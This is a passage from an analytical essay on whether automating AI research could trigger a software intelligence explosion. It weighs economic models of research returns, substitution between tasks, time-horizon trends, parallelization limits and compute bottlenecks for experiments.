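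AI companies could provide that longer record without running a special experiment. Forethought has proposed that they continuously measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders, mainly as an early warning of acceleration. If a company also kept monthly records of its research staff, its agents' work and its compute for experiments, outsiders could fit Jones's law to the data, as Erdil and colleagues did for Stockfish. They could then test whether the law holds for an AI company before using it to predict how an automated one would behave.

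## Can more copies replace better researchers and the remaining human work?

Using the returns r means treating research effort as a single total, so that enough weak researchers always equal one excellent one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research and gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If it were true, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better research than Radford. The same assumption implies that enough copies of a mediocre model could replace a better model, or the people who still do what the model can't.

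METR's test on the NanoGPT contest somewhat supports the objection, because the AI agents seemed able to find only some kinds of improvement, however much they spent. If much of AI research is like this, the number of copies could grow quickly without research speeding up, even with r above one.

### Research as a set of tasks

In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks, and extra output on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much it makes up. When σ is zero, the scarcest task alone limits progress, and that limit loosens as σ rises towards one. Tadepalli's baseline is 0.61.

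Better software helps research in two ways. It raises capability, the share α of research tasks that AI can do at all, and it raises efficiency, the research output that a unit of inference compute yields on those tasks. When the technology level A rises by 1%, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent, and the output of each unit of compute rises by η percent. On fixed hardware this gives

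1 − α = A^(−μ)

X = X₀ × A^η

where X is the labour of all the AI copies, in human-researcher equivalents, and X₀ is a constant that depends on the hardware.

A company with H human researchers gets the most research done by putting AI on the tasks it can do and people on the rest. Its research capacity is then

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This formula applies as long as each automated task gets more labour than each human-only task. If AI can do so many tasks that it would have less labour per task than the people do, some people go back to helping with automated tasks, and R is H + X. The table shows R as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone, with σ = 0.61.

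| AI labour compared with human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 9.9 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 33 | 91 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 52 | 515 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 62 | 2,170 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited copies would raise research capacity less than sixfold. People can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the labour on each of those tasks, and the abundant AI output elsewhere makes up for some of the remaining shortage. If σ were zero, that output would make up for none of the shortage, and capacity could at most double. But if AI labour only equals the human staff, raising the automated share from 50% to 95% makes no difference to research capacity.

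### The two conditions for acceleration

The general formula for the ceiling with unlimited copies is H × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)). When A rises by 1%, this ceiling rises by μ/(1−σ) percent, while the supply of AI labour rises by η percent. In the long run, research capacity grows at the slower of these two rates. Progress accelerates only if that growth, after the parallelization penalty λ, outpaces the rising difficulty of ideas β. This gives two conditions:

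λη > β

λμ > (1−σ)β

Dividing each left-hand side by its right-hand side gives a return that must exceed one. The efficiency return, λη/β, is estimated at 1.07 from the growth rates of efficiency and staff. The capability return, λμ/((1−σ)β), is the number of times the ceiling doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

Suppose λ and β are both 1. With σ = 0.61, the second condition requires μ to be above 0.39, so each doubling of A has to remove at least 24% of the remaining human-only tasks. If σ were zero, each doubling would have to remove half of them.

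If efficiency is the only thing that improves fast enough, the tasks that only humans can do eventually limit the pace of everything else. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which activities that don't become more productive take up a growing share of the total cost. With μ = 0.2 in the example, the ceiling rises by only 0.51% for each 1% rise in A. However little compute each copy needs, each doubling of A eventually takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

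If capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't, the company has a fixed amount of AI labour to spread over more and more tasks. Research capacity can't exceed H + X, and X isn't growing quickly. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because a growing population of researchers keeps progress going in Jones's model, and learning new tasks doesn't add researchers.

In this model AI never does all of the research, because the human-only share, 1 − α, keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Progress can still accelerate without limit if that share shrinks fast enough. This makes the second condition useful for measurement, since researchers can observe the speed of automation today, before anyone has automated the whole job.

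The model doesn't completely answer the Radford objection. Within a single task, Tadepalli still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so an AI that does the task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower cost. That assumption is more reasonable for debugging a training run than for choosing a research direction, where many adequate choices may be worth less than one very good one.

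### Estimating capability from time horizons

No complete public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far it has automated each one, but it published only aggregate shares. Tadepalli therefore estimates the speed of automation from time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

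The estimate assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. It weights each task by its hours of work. It also assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work-hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). The share of work that only humans can do then shrinks at k times the growth rate of the horizon. With Tadepalli's baseline of k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work, whatever the horizon's starting length.

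The horizon data come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which found that the leading models' horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or by 1.93 log points a year. Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which a company with fixed hardware couldn't repeat. Using the work of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to software. With research staff growing by 0.86 log points a year, the capability return is

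1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93 ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

At this rate, each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling on research capacity about 11-fold. The 95% interval is 0.60 to 8.22.

The weakest input is probably k, which Tadepalli fitted to only the 15 tasks in the sample that were longer than four hours. Lowering the cutoff to one hour gives k = 0.52, while a set of real programming jobs from open-source projects gives 1.87. The substitution elasticity, σ, is almost as weak, because nobody has estimated it for AI and human labour in research. Its baseline of 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of the wider economy, and its range is 0 to 0.83. The capability return stays above one if only one input is set to its lowest value, at 1.37 for k and 1.35 for σ. If both are set to their lowest values, it falls to 0.53 and the condition fails.

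The sample also contains few very long tasks. METR had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Tadepalli left out the others because their lengths were estimates. The longest task in the sample took 18.5 hours. Leaving out long tasks makes the tail look thinner than it is, which raises k and therefore the capability return.

We can check the fit by how much work it leaves for people. In the sample, 74% of work-hours are in tasks longer than four hours. With k = 1.31, only about 6% would be in tasks longer than 27 hours, and 0.6% in tasks longer than a working month of 160 hours. That seems too low for research, where some projects take many months, though most of them may be divisible into shorter tasks. With k = 0.52, about 27% of the work would be in tasks longer than 27 hours.

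### What the simulation shows

Tadepalli combined these uncertainties in a simulation that drew values for six inputs 200,000 times and tested both conditions each time. The table shows the share of draws with each outcome.

| | Capability return above one | Capability return one or below |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return above one | 49% | 7% |
| Efficiency return one or below | 37% | 7% |

Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws, so it is more likely than capability to be the bottleneck. The median capability return in the simulation was 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45, because the baseline values of k and σ are both near the top of their ranges.

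Most of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs comes from the rate of efficiency progress. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the variance, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

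The 49% is the share of draws that met both conditions, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The draws came from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. For example, every value of σ from 0 to 0.83 got the same weight because the true value is unknown, and nobody has evidence that these values are equally likely. The data also describe past research done mostly by people, and the model itself may be wrong.

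The figure depends heavily on the choice of sources. The pooled efficiency rate of 0.92 log points a year falls to 0.63 if we combine the price-based estimate only with the scale-independent training estimate. With the same relative spread, the efficiency condition would then hold in only about 24% of draws, so at most that share could have an explosion. If we used the price-based rate of 1.17 alone, the condition would hold in about 76%. Both choices are defensible, so the simulation is more useful for showing which measurements matter than for estimating how likely an explosion is.

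### Would faster growth in time horizons change the result?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are still rising fast and getting harder to measure. The horizon may therefore be growing faster than the trend since 2023 implies. METR's January data already showed a steeper trend for models released since 2024, with the horizon doubling every 88.6 days, or growing by 2.86 log points a year. Using this growth rate in the formula raises the capability return from 3.45 to about 5.1. The rate is above Tadepalli's range of 1.57 to 2.36, but varying the horizon's growth within that range explained almost none of the uncertainty about an explosion.

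Faster automation would also have a limited effect. The efficiency condition held without the capability condition in only 7% of draws, so even if capability improved fast enough that its condition always held, the share of draws with an explosion would rise only from 49% to 56%. Longer time horizons are therefore weak evidence about whether the software loop would accelerate, unless the models also become cheaper to run at a given level of ability.

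A slowdown in the horizon's growth would matter more. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, the capability condition fails if the horizon takes longer than about 15 months to double. With the simulation's median return instead, that threshold is about nine months. Neither threshold is close to the measured doubling time, so the main question is whether the measured trend also applies to real research.

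The trend seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That uncertainty matters little for the capability return, which depends only on how fast the horizon grows. One untested possibility is that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

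The mix of tasks also affects the trend. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's previous set of tasks and 131 days on the newer one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people about two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend since 2023 includes this easier range, because METR estimated GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes.

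Growth hasn't slowed noticeably since models got past that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled about every 3.7 months, although the uncertainty on both figures is large.

Unlike real research, most of METR's tasks have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. Its November 2026 update included tasks that need more judgement, and the models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results conflict with the assumption that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon.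 If some short tasks stay human-only because they need judgement, a longer horizon won't automate them, and the human-only share will shrink more slowly than the formula implies.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap wouldn't change the capability return, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one from June to October 2026. If that continues, a return estimated from benchmark tasks will be too high. However, four months is a short period for measuring a trend, and users may have given the agents harder work as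 the agents improved.

### What the model leaves out

The only compute in Tadepalli's model is the inference compute that runs the automated researchers. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so both conditions could hold and a shortage of experiments could still stop the loop.

The model may also understate what AI could achieve. It measures capability only by which human tasks AI can do. If an AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count it as more efficient at that task, with no separate way for superhuman judgement to drive progress. Some forecasts of an explosion, including *AI 2027*, depend heavily on this kind of improvement.

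The model assumes that some work always requires humans, so it isn't suited to studying full automation. If AI could do every task, the capability condition would no longer matter, and the simple test of whether the efficiency return r is above one would apply again. The loop would still fizzle if r were below one.

Tadepalli concludes that a government could prevent an explosion in the model by keeping the efficiency return at or below one, no matter how fast capability improved, because both conditions have to hold. This would take a reduction of only about 6% from the baseline of 1.07. Slowing capability progress would not affect long-run acceleration until the capability return fell below the efficiency return, which would take a reduction of almost 70%.

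Such a cap would be harder to implement than the 6% figure suggests. The efficiency return could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. At the lower end no cap is necessary, and at the upper end the reduction would have to be 60%. A regulator would need to measure efficiency and research effort far more accurately than anyone has so far. The cap would also have to cover more than running costs, because efficiency in the model includes doing the same task better with the same compute. It would therefore restrict most improvements in how well AI models do work they can already do, including many improvements that customers want.

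### How much do parallel researchers duplicate?

Even if AI can do every task and becomes cheaper to run, a larger workforce may waste much of its effort by duplicating work. The exponent λ measures this loss, and it has a large effect on how quickly the loop accelerates at a given r. With r = 1.2, the pace of progress doubles after this much improvement:

| λ | Doublings of efficiency needed | Total efficiency gain |
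|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 64-fold |
| 0.6 | 10 | about 1,000-fold |
| 0.3 | 20 | about 1 million-fold |

At the lowest of these values, software might reach its limits before anyone noticed much acceleration.

The evidence for any particular value of λ is thin. Forethought assumes λ = 0.6 rather than estimating it from data. It also assumes that thinking and experiments each contribute half of software progress, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2^0.3, an increase of about 23%. Its range for that exponent is 0.15 to 0.6. Chan and colleagues used an average λ of 1.40, more than twice Forethought's value. Historical records can't settle which value is right because they barely separate λ from β.

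The penalty applies to the number of researchers, not to how fast each one thinks. On Forethought's assumptions, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while having the same researchers think 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times as fast. A company might therefore prefer fewer, faster copies even though they produce less in total. In Dean's example, the same chips can run either 440,000 copies or 1,000 faster ones. The faster copies produce a fifteenth as many tokens in total, but with Forethought's exponents they would make progress 88% as fast. If λ is as low as Forethought assumes, measuring a workforce by its total output greatly overstates the advantage of having many copies.

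### Trammell's missing parameter

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that there is a limit to how much research effort a project can use at any given time. With a constant λ, by contrast, a company could reach any pace of progress by adding enough researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a team trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

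Better tools can raise that limit. For instance, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and adds them to the usual model as a separate input. The amount of useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology to divide, coordinate and combine their work. One example from AI research is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

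Trammell describes three possible outcomes after automation. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing further acceleration.

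As a simple model of this, suppose the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows as A^ω. When this limit holds research back, the loop accelerates only if λω > β, which is the efficiency condition with ω in place of η. If λ = 1, β = 0.8 and η = 1, then r is 1.25 and, without the limit, the pace of progress doubles after five doublings of A. With the limit, it takes ten doublings if ω = 0.9. The pace stays constant if ω = 0.8 and falls if ω = 0.7.

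Nobody has measured ω, and past data on r may reveal little about it. Trammell thinks research has usually been short of researchers rather than ways to coordinate them, so the limit rarely showed up in the data. A historical estimate of r above one therefore doesn't establish that the loop would accelerate, though an estimate below one still implies that it would fizzle on fixed inputs.

AI researchers could be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge as existing ones, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could greatly raise the limit on how many can work together. If so, the limit might not matter until the workforce had grown a great deal. But a single increase doesn't keep the limit rising, and raising it further is a research problem of its own.

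Identical copies also tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred copies of Einstein. Teams of today's models are much less varied than human teams of the same size, although developers may eventually be able to train more varied ones. Each copy could also become a better researcher, which would speed up progress even if no more copies could work at once.

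Coordination can't remove every delay, because many experiments and training runs consist of steps that each need the result of the one before. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or a method with fewer steps can shorten such a sequence.

Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as improving NanoGPT training, for a fixed period. This would show at what size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. The period is fixed because over a longer one the remaining improvements also get harder to find, and that effect would be difficult to separate from the effect of repeated work. The history of the NanoGPT contest could provide a cheaper test. If the improvements work independently, a large team could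 have found them all at once. But if most of them work only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order, and more copies would have saved little time.

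## Can a growing workforce make progress without more compute for experiments?

Copies that never repeat each other's work still need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies and sets aside 10,000 chips for experiments, or ten per copy. After inference efficiency doubles ten times, the company can run about a million copies, but it still has 10,000 chips for experiments, or one for every hundred copies. Researchers often can't tell whether a change helps until they train a model with it, so the extra copies might spend most of their time waiting for results.

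Even a high steady pace may be impossible. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the sceptic's argument that later improvements are harder to find and take more experiments, so progress on fixed hardware slows once the copies are using the chips as well as anyone could.

AI copies and experiments also compete for the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as a sign of how valuable AI has become for research. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it may still be small. If it keeps growing on a fixed stock of chips, other uses have to shrink, and experiments are the largest of these.

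### Three cases

Whether a shortage of experiments stops the loop depends on how well thinking can replace them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the source of the copy-count formula, combines the two inputs into a single research effort:

E = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight of experimental compute. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily labour can replace experiments, whereas in Tadepalli's model it measured how easily one research task can replace another. If K stays fixed while L grows in proportion to efficiency, there are three cases.

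| σ | Effect of adding copies without limit | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Thinking can take the place of experiments | λ/β > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Effort keeps rising, but less than in proportion | (1 − γ) × λ/β > 1 |
| Below 1 | Effort approaches a ceiling | β < 0 |

When σ is above one, an explosion depends on the ordinary test of whether r exceeds one. With σ below one, research effort can never exceed γ^(σ/(σ−1)) × K, however many copies the company runs. Once effort has nearly stopped growing, progress can speed up only if improvements get easier to find as software improves (a negative β). If that were so, a fixed staff of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, so in their model a σ below one all but rules out a software intelligence explosion.

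### How low is the ceiling?

The condition for σ below one describes where the loop ends up, but a lot of progress could happen before then. Forethought calculates the highest possible pace if labour and experiments start with equal weight. The table adds the pace for two workforce sizes, with λ = 1 and today's pace set to 1. The last two columns show how large r must be for progress to be speeding up at each of those sizes.

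| σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times | Ceiling | r needed at 10 times | r needed at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 11 | 1,001 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 17 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none | 2 | 2 |

Economists' estimates of σ between labour and capital elsewhere in the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If they applied to AI research, they would cap progress at between roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI used a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency rose tenfold.

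Forethought doubts that these estimates apply. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas the loop would change it by several orders of magnitude. Long-run estimates are also higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever is abundant, and AI researchers might reorganise their work in days. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited expert labour, Forethought finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which would put σ between 0.83 and 1.

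Within that range, the exact value of σ hardly affects the pace of progress until the workforce has grown enormously, but it has a larger effect on acceleration. As copies become abundant, each additional copy contributes less, so the r needed to keep progress accelerating rises. With σ = 0.83, the required r reaches 5 when the workforce has grown a thousandfold, and most estimates of r are far lower. At that point, a company's larger workforce could be producing progress at ten times today's pace, and that pace could still fall afterward.

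### What companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek made between compute and staff. If a company keeps its costs down, halving the price of compute relative to wages should raise its compute per employee by a factor of 2^σ. They collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year, and compared compute per employee with the relative price.

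Measuring research compute in raw operations gave σ = 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily. Measuring it in near-frontier experiments, which are tests sized in proportion to the company's largest training runs, gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The first estimate is clearly above one and the second clearly below it, even with error margins widened to allow for bad data.

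The same records can support both answers. Suppose a company's compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages over some years, while its largest training run and its research compute per employee each grow 100-fold.

| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | one tenth | ten times |
| Amount per employee | 100 times | unchanged |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0 |

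How easily the company seems to switch from people to compute depends on whether compute is measured in operations or in experiments. When the price of an operation fell tenfold, the company used 100 times as many operations per employee, which suggests that it switches easily. But each near-frontier experiment now needs 100 times as many operations, so it costs ten times as much. The company still ran just as many of these experiments per employee, which suggests that nothing could replace them.

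The near-frontier estimate also relies on an assumption about research compute, which companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, so fixing the ratio keeps that number constant, and only headcount can change with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

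The ratio is also in doubt. If 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, as Epoch AI estimates, the ratio was nine, which is 27 times the ratio used to estimate σ. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of training. An error of the same factor every year wouldn't affect either estimate of σ, but both would be affected if the ratio changed as the companies grew.

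The data for the raw-compute estimate are somewhat better. But if that estimate were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the result, and the result changed completely. Whitfill and Wu found the same contradiction in every variation they tried, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The study is still useful because it shows that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models.

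### The middle case, and a correction to r

With σ exactly one, experiments hold the loop back without imposing a ceiling. Let α be labour's weight in research, equal to 1 − γ (Tadepalli used the same letter for the share of tasks AI can do). Research effort is then K^(1−α) × L^α. Doubling the copies multiplies it by 2^α, and the return that decides whether the loop speeds up is

λα/β

For a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experimental compute have each tripled every year, growing by 1.10 log points. If labour and experiments have equal weight, research effort grew by

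0.5 × 1.10 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 1.10 log points a year

Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives an r of 1, exactly at the threshold. But half of the growth in effort came from new chips. On fixed hardware, only the labour half can grow, so with α = 0.5 the return falls to 0.5. If λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency then takes 41% longer than the last. The loop would speed up only if the measured r were above 2.

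Labour's weight is hard to observe, but we can roughly estimate it from spending. A company that minimises its costs gets the same progress from the last dollar spent on either input, and each input's weight then equals its share of spending. Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending, which leaves about a third for labour. In METR's NanoGPT tests, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. If companies can't hire as many good researchers as they would like at current wages, labour's true weight is higher than its share of spending.

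The table applies the correction to three of the efficiency rates from the uncorrected estimates of r. It uses growth rates of 0.86 log points a year for staff and 1.3 for compute spending. The last column shows the case where experiments don't matter at all.

| Efficiency growth (log points a year) | α = 1/3 | α = 1/2 | α = 2/3 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate (0.92) | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
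| Inference prices (1.17) | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 1.36 |
| Ho's guess for all training (2.30) | 0.66 | 1.06 | 1.52 | 2.7 |

The loop would speed up only if labour's weight were above 0.96 at the pooled rate, or above 0.81 at the price-based rate. Only Ho's tenfold guess, the rate least suited to counting copies, gives a return above one when experiments have substantial weight. If σ is one or lower, the evidence on r, which looked evenly balanced, clearly favours a fizzle on fixed hardware.

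In its March 2025 report, Forethought makes a similar correction for fixed hardware by judgement, lowering its range from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2. The middle case with equal weights gives the same halving. Forethought's main concern is that past software progress may have depended on growing hardware, because more chips allowed more and larger experiments. On fixed hardware, researchers would also have to keep searching at a scale they had already explored. Forethought would lean towards the lower end of the range if progress needs large experiments, and the upper end if better prompts and helper programs can achieve a lot.

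Chan and colleagues agree that compute growth biases historical estimates of r upwards, but they don't quantify the bias. Their projection of a tenfold faster pace within about a year and a half uses uncorrected values and assumes no other bottleneck appears. With α = 0.5, the same λ and β (1.40 and 1.01) give a return of 0.69, and progress slows from the start.

### Better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

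So far we have treated the number of experiments as fixed, but it can grow without more compute. Researchers need compute only to run experiments, and better algorithms let them run more experiments with the same amount. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can test twice as many such models. In Forethought's example, once a laptop can train a system the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop can run GPT-3-sized experiments.

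If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed per copy, the number of experiments and the number of copies double together. Research effort then doubles too, whatever σ is, so it no longer has a ceiling. The condition for acceleration is again λ/β > 1 in all three cases.

However, most experiments are training runs, so the compute they need depends on training efficiency, which at a fixed scale may improve more slowly than inference efficiency. Patel and Han measured a gain of 0.45 log points a year for small models, compared with a fall of 1.17 in inference prices. At those rates, a 1% gain in inference efficiency would come with a reduction of only about 0.38% in the compute each experiment needs. With σ below one, the scarcer input sets the long-run pace, so r would have to exceed 2.6. The two rates come from very different samples, so the 2.6 threshold is only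 an illustration.

In the middle case, cheaper experiments don't change whether the loop speeds up, because they also helped in the years that the estimates of r come from. In the example where everything triples each year, a company with three times the compute and experiments at a third of the cost could run nine times as many experiments each year. Counting experiments instead of chips, research effort grew by

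0.5 × 1.10 + 0.5 × 2.20 = 1.65 log points a year

This lowers r from 1 to 0.67. On fixed hardware both inputs grow with efficiency, so we no longer have to halve r, but 0.67 is still below one. To change the outcome, the compute needed per experiment would have to fall faster, relative to gains in efficiency, than it did in the past.

### Smaller and better experiments

Automated researchers might make progress without more compute by learning more from each unit of it. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If automated researchers can do this routinely, they could skip most large experiments.

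Whitfill and Wu include this ability in their near-frontier model as a multiplier, x. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000 and the company can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. But a fixed x doesn't affect the condition for acceleration, because it raises the ceiling only once. To affect that condition, predictions would have to work from smaller and smaller runs as the workforce grew.

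Experiments may have a lot of room to shrink. If the workforce grows a thousandfold and runs a thousand times as many experiments on the same compute, tests at a thousandth of full size would have to shrink to a millionth. For a training run of 10^26 operations, that is 10^20, still ten times the size of the runs in which Patel and Han compared datasets. But small runs can give inaccurate predictions about large ones. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues extrapolated from their small runs to the scale of 2023 models, an error of 25% in one slope changed the predicted gain by a factor of 7 to 11. Automated researchers who trusted such predictions could choose the wrong design for a full training run.

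More thinking could also reduce wasted compute. Forethought suggests that abundant AI researchers could remove bugs before a run starts, choose the most promising tests, stop a run as soon as its result is clear and analyse every outcome in depth. These savings could come quickly, but they have a limit. If three quarters of a company's experimental compute goes to runs that teach it nothing, eliminating those runs would make its experimental compute at most four times as productive.

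Researchers could also turn to work that needs few large runs, such as fine-tuning, prompting and writing the programs around a model. Forethought sees this as a flaw in the formula with σ below one, which assumes that the scarcest input limits progress. If there are several routes to better AI, the company needs only one that isn't limited by compute. This is a good reason to expect σ to be higher in AI research than in a factory. The argument is weaker if the routes that need little compute run out first, and nobody has measured how much progress they could provide without advances in training.

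### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

Suppose results from small runs don't carry over to large ones, and a useful test has to use about 1% of the compute of the company's largest training run. A company that doubles training efficiency will usually train a more capable model with the same compute. A test at 1% of that run still takes as much compute as before, so the number of useful tests doesn't rise. Chan and colleagues conclude that efficiency gains alone can't remove the bottleneck in this case, because the gains improve experiments and training runs in the same proportion. They call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and say more data is needed on whether experiments have to grow with the largest training run.

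Forethought replies that if this argument were right, algorithmic progress would have slowed over the past ten years, and that it didn't. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute during that time, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell considerably.

This is evidence against the extreme result of σ near zero, but it would be stronger if small experiments had stayed equally informative. Researchers learned a lot more from them at the end of the decade than at the start, because they had worked out how performance changes with scale. The number of useful experiments may therefore have held steady or risen while the number of large ones fell. Part of the measured progress also came from larger training runs, which made existing algorithms more valuable. On fixed hardware the largest runs would stop growing, so the number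 of near-frontier experiments would at least stop falling.

A company can also avoid the problem by keeping its models' capability constant. If it uses each gain in training efficiency to produce an equally capable model with less compute, its largest training run shrinks, and so does a test that uses 1% of that run's compute. A loop that only adds copies could work this way. But the company's researchers would not become more capable, and without that improvement, r is below one on fixed hardware, according to Forethought's numbers.

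More capable researchers might need fewer experiments for each discovery. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Economic estimates of σ are based on adding workers and don't include this effect. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but the comparison covers only existing human ability, which AI researchers might exceed.

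Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. It defines the explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, on existing hardware. Forethought describes the note containing this estimate as rough, and expects that a compute shortage would probably matter only in the later stages. This expectation is more likely to hold for the overall pace of progress than for acceleration, because the r needed for acceleration starts at 2 with equal weights and rises as soon as σ is below one.

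### Tests with AI researchers

By 2026, researchers could directly test how much thinking longer improves the results from a fixed set of experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, ran Claude Opus 5.0 as a researcher at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, the model had to keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model's compute multiplier, which measures how efficiently its choices use the compute for experiments, rose with the number of tokens across the four settings.

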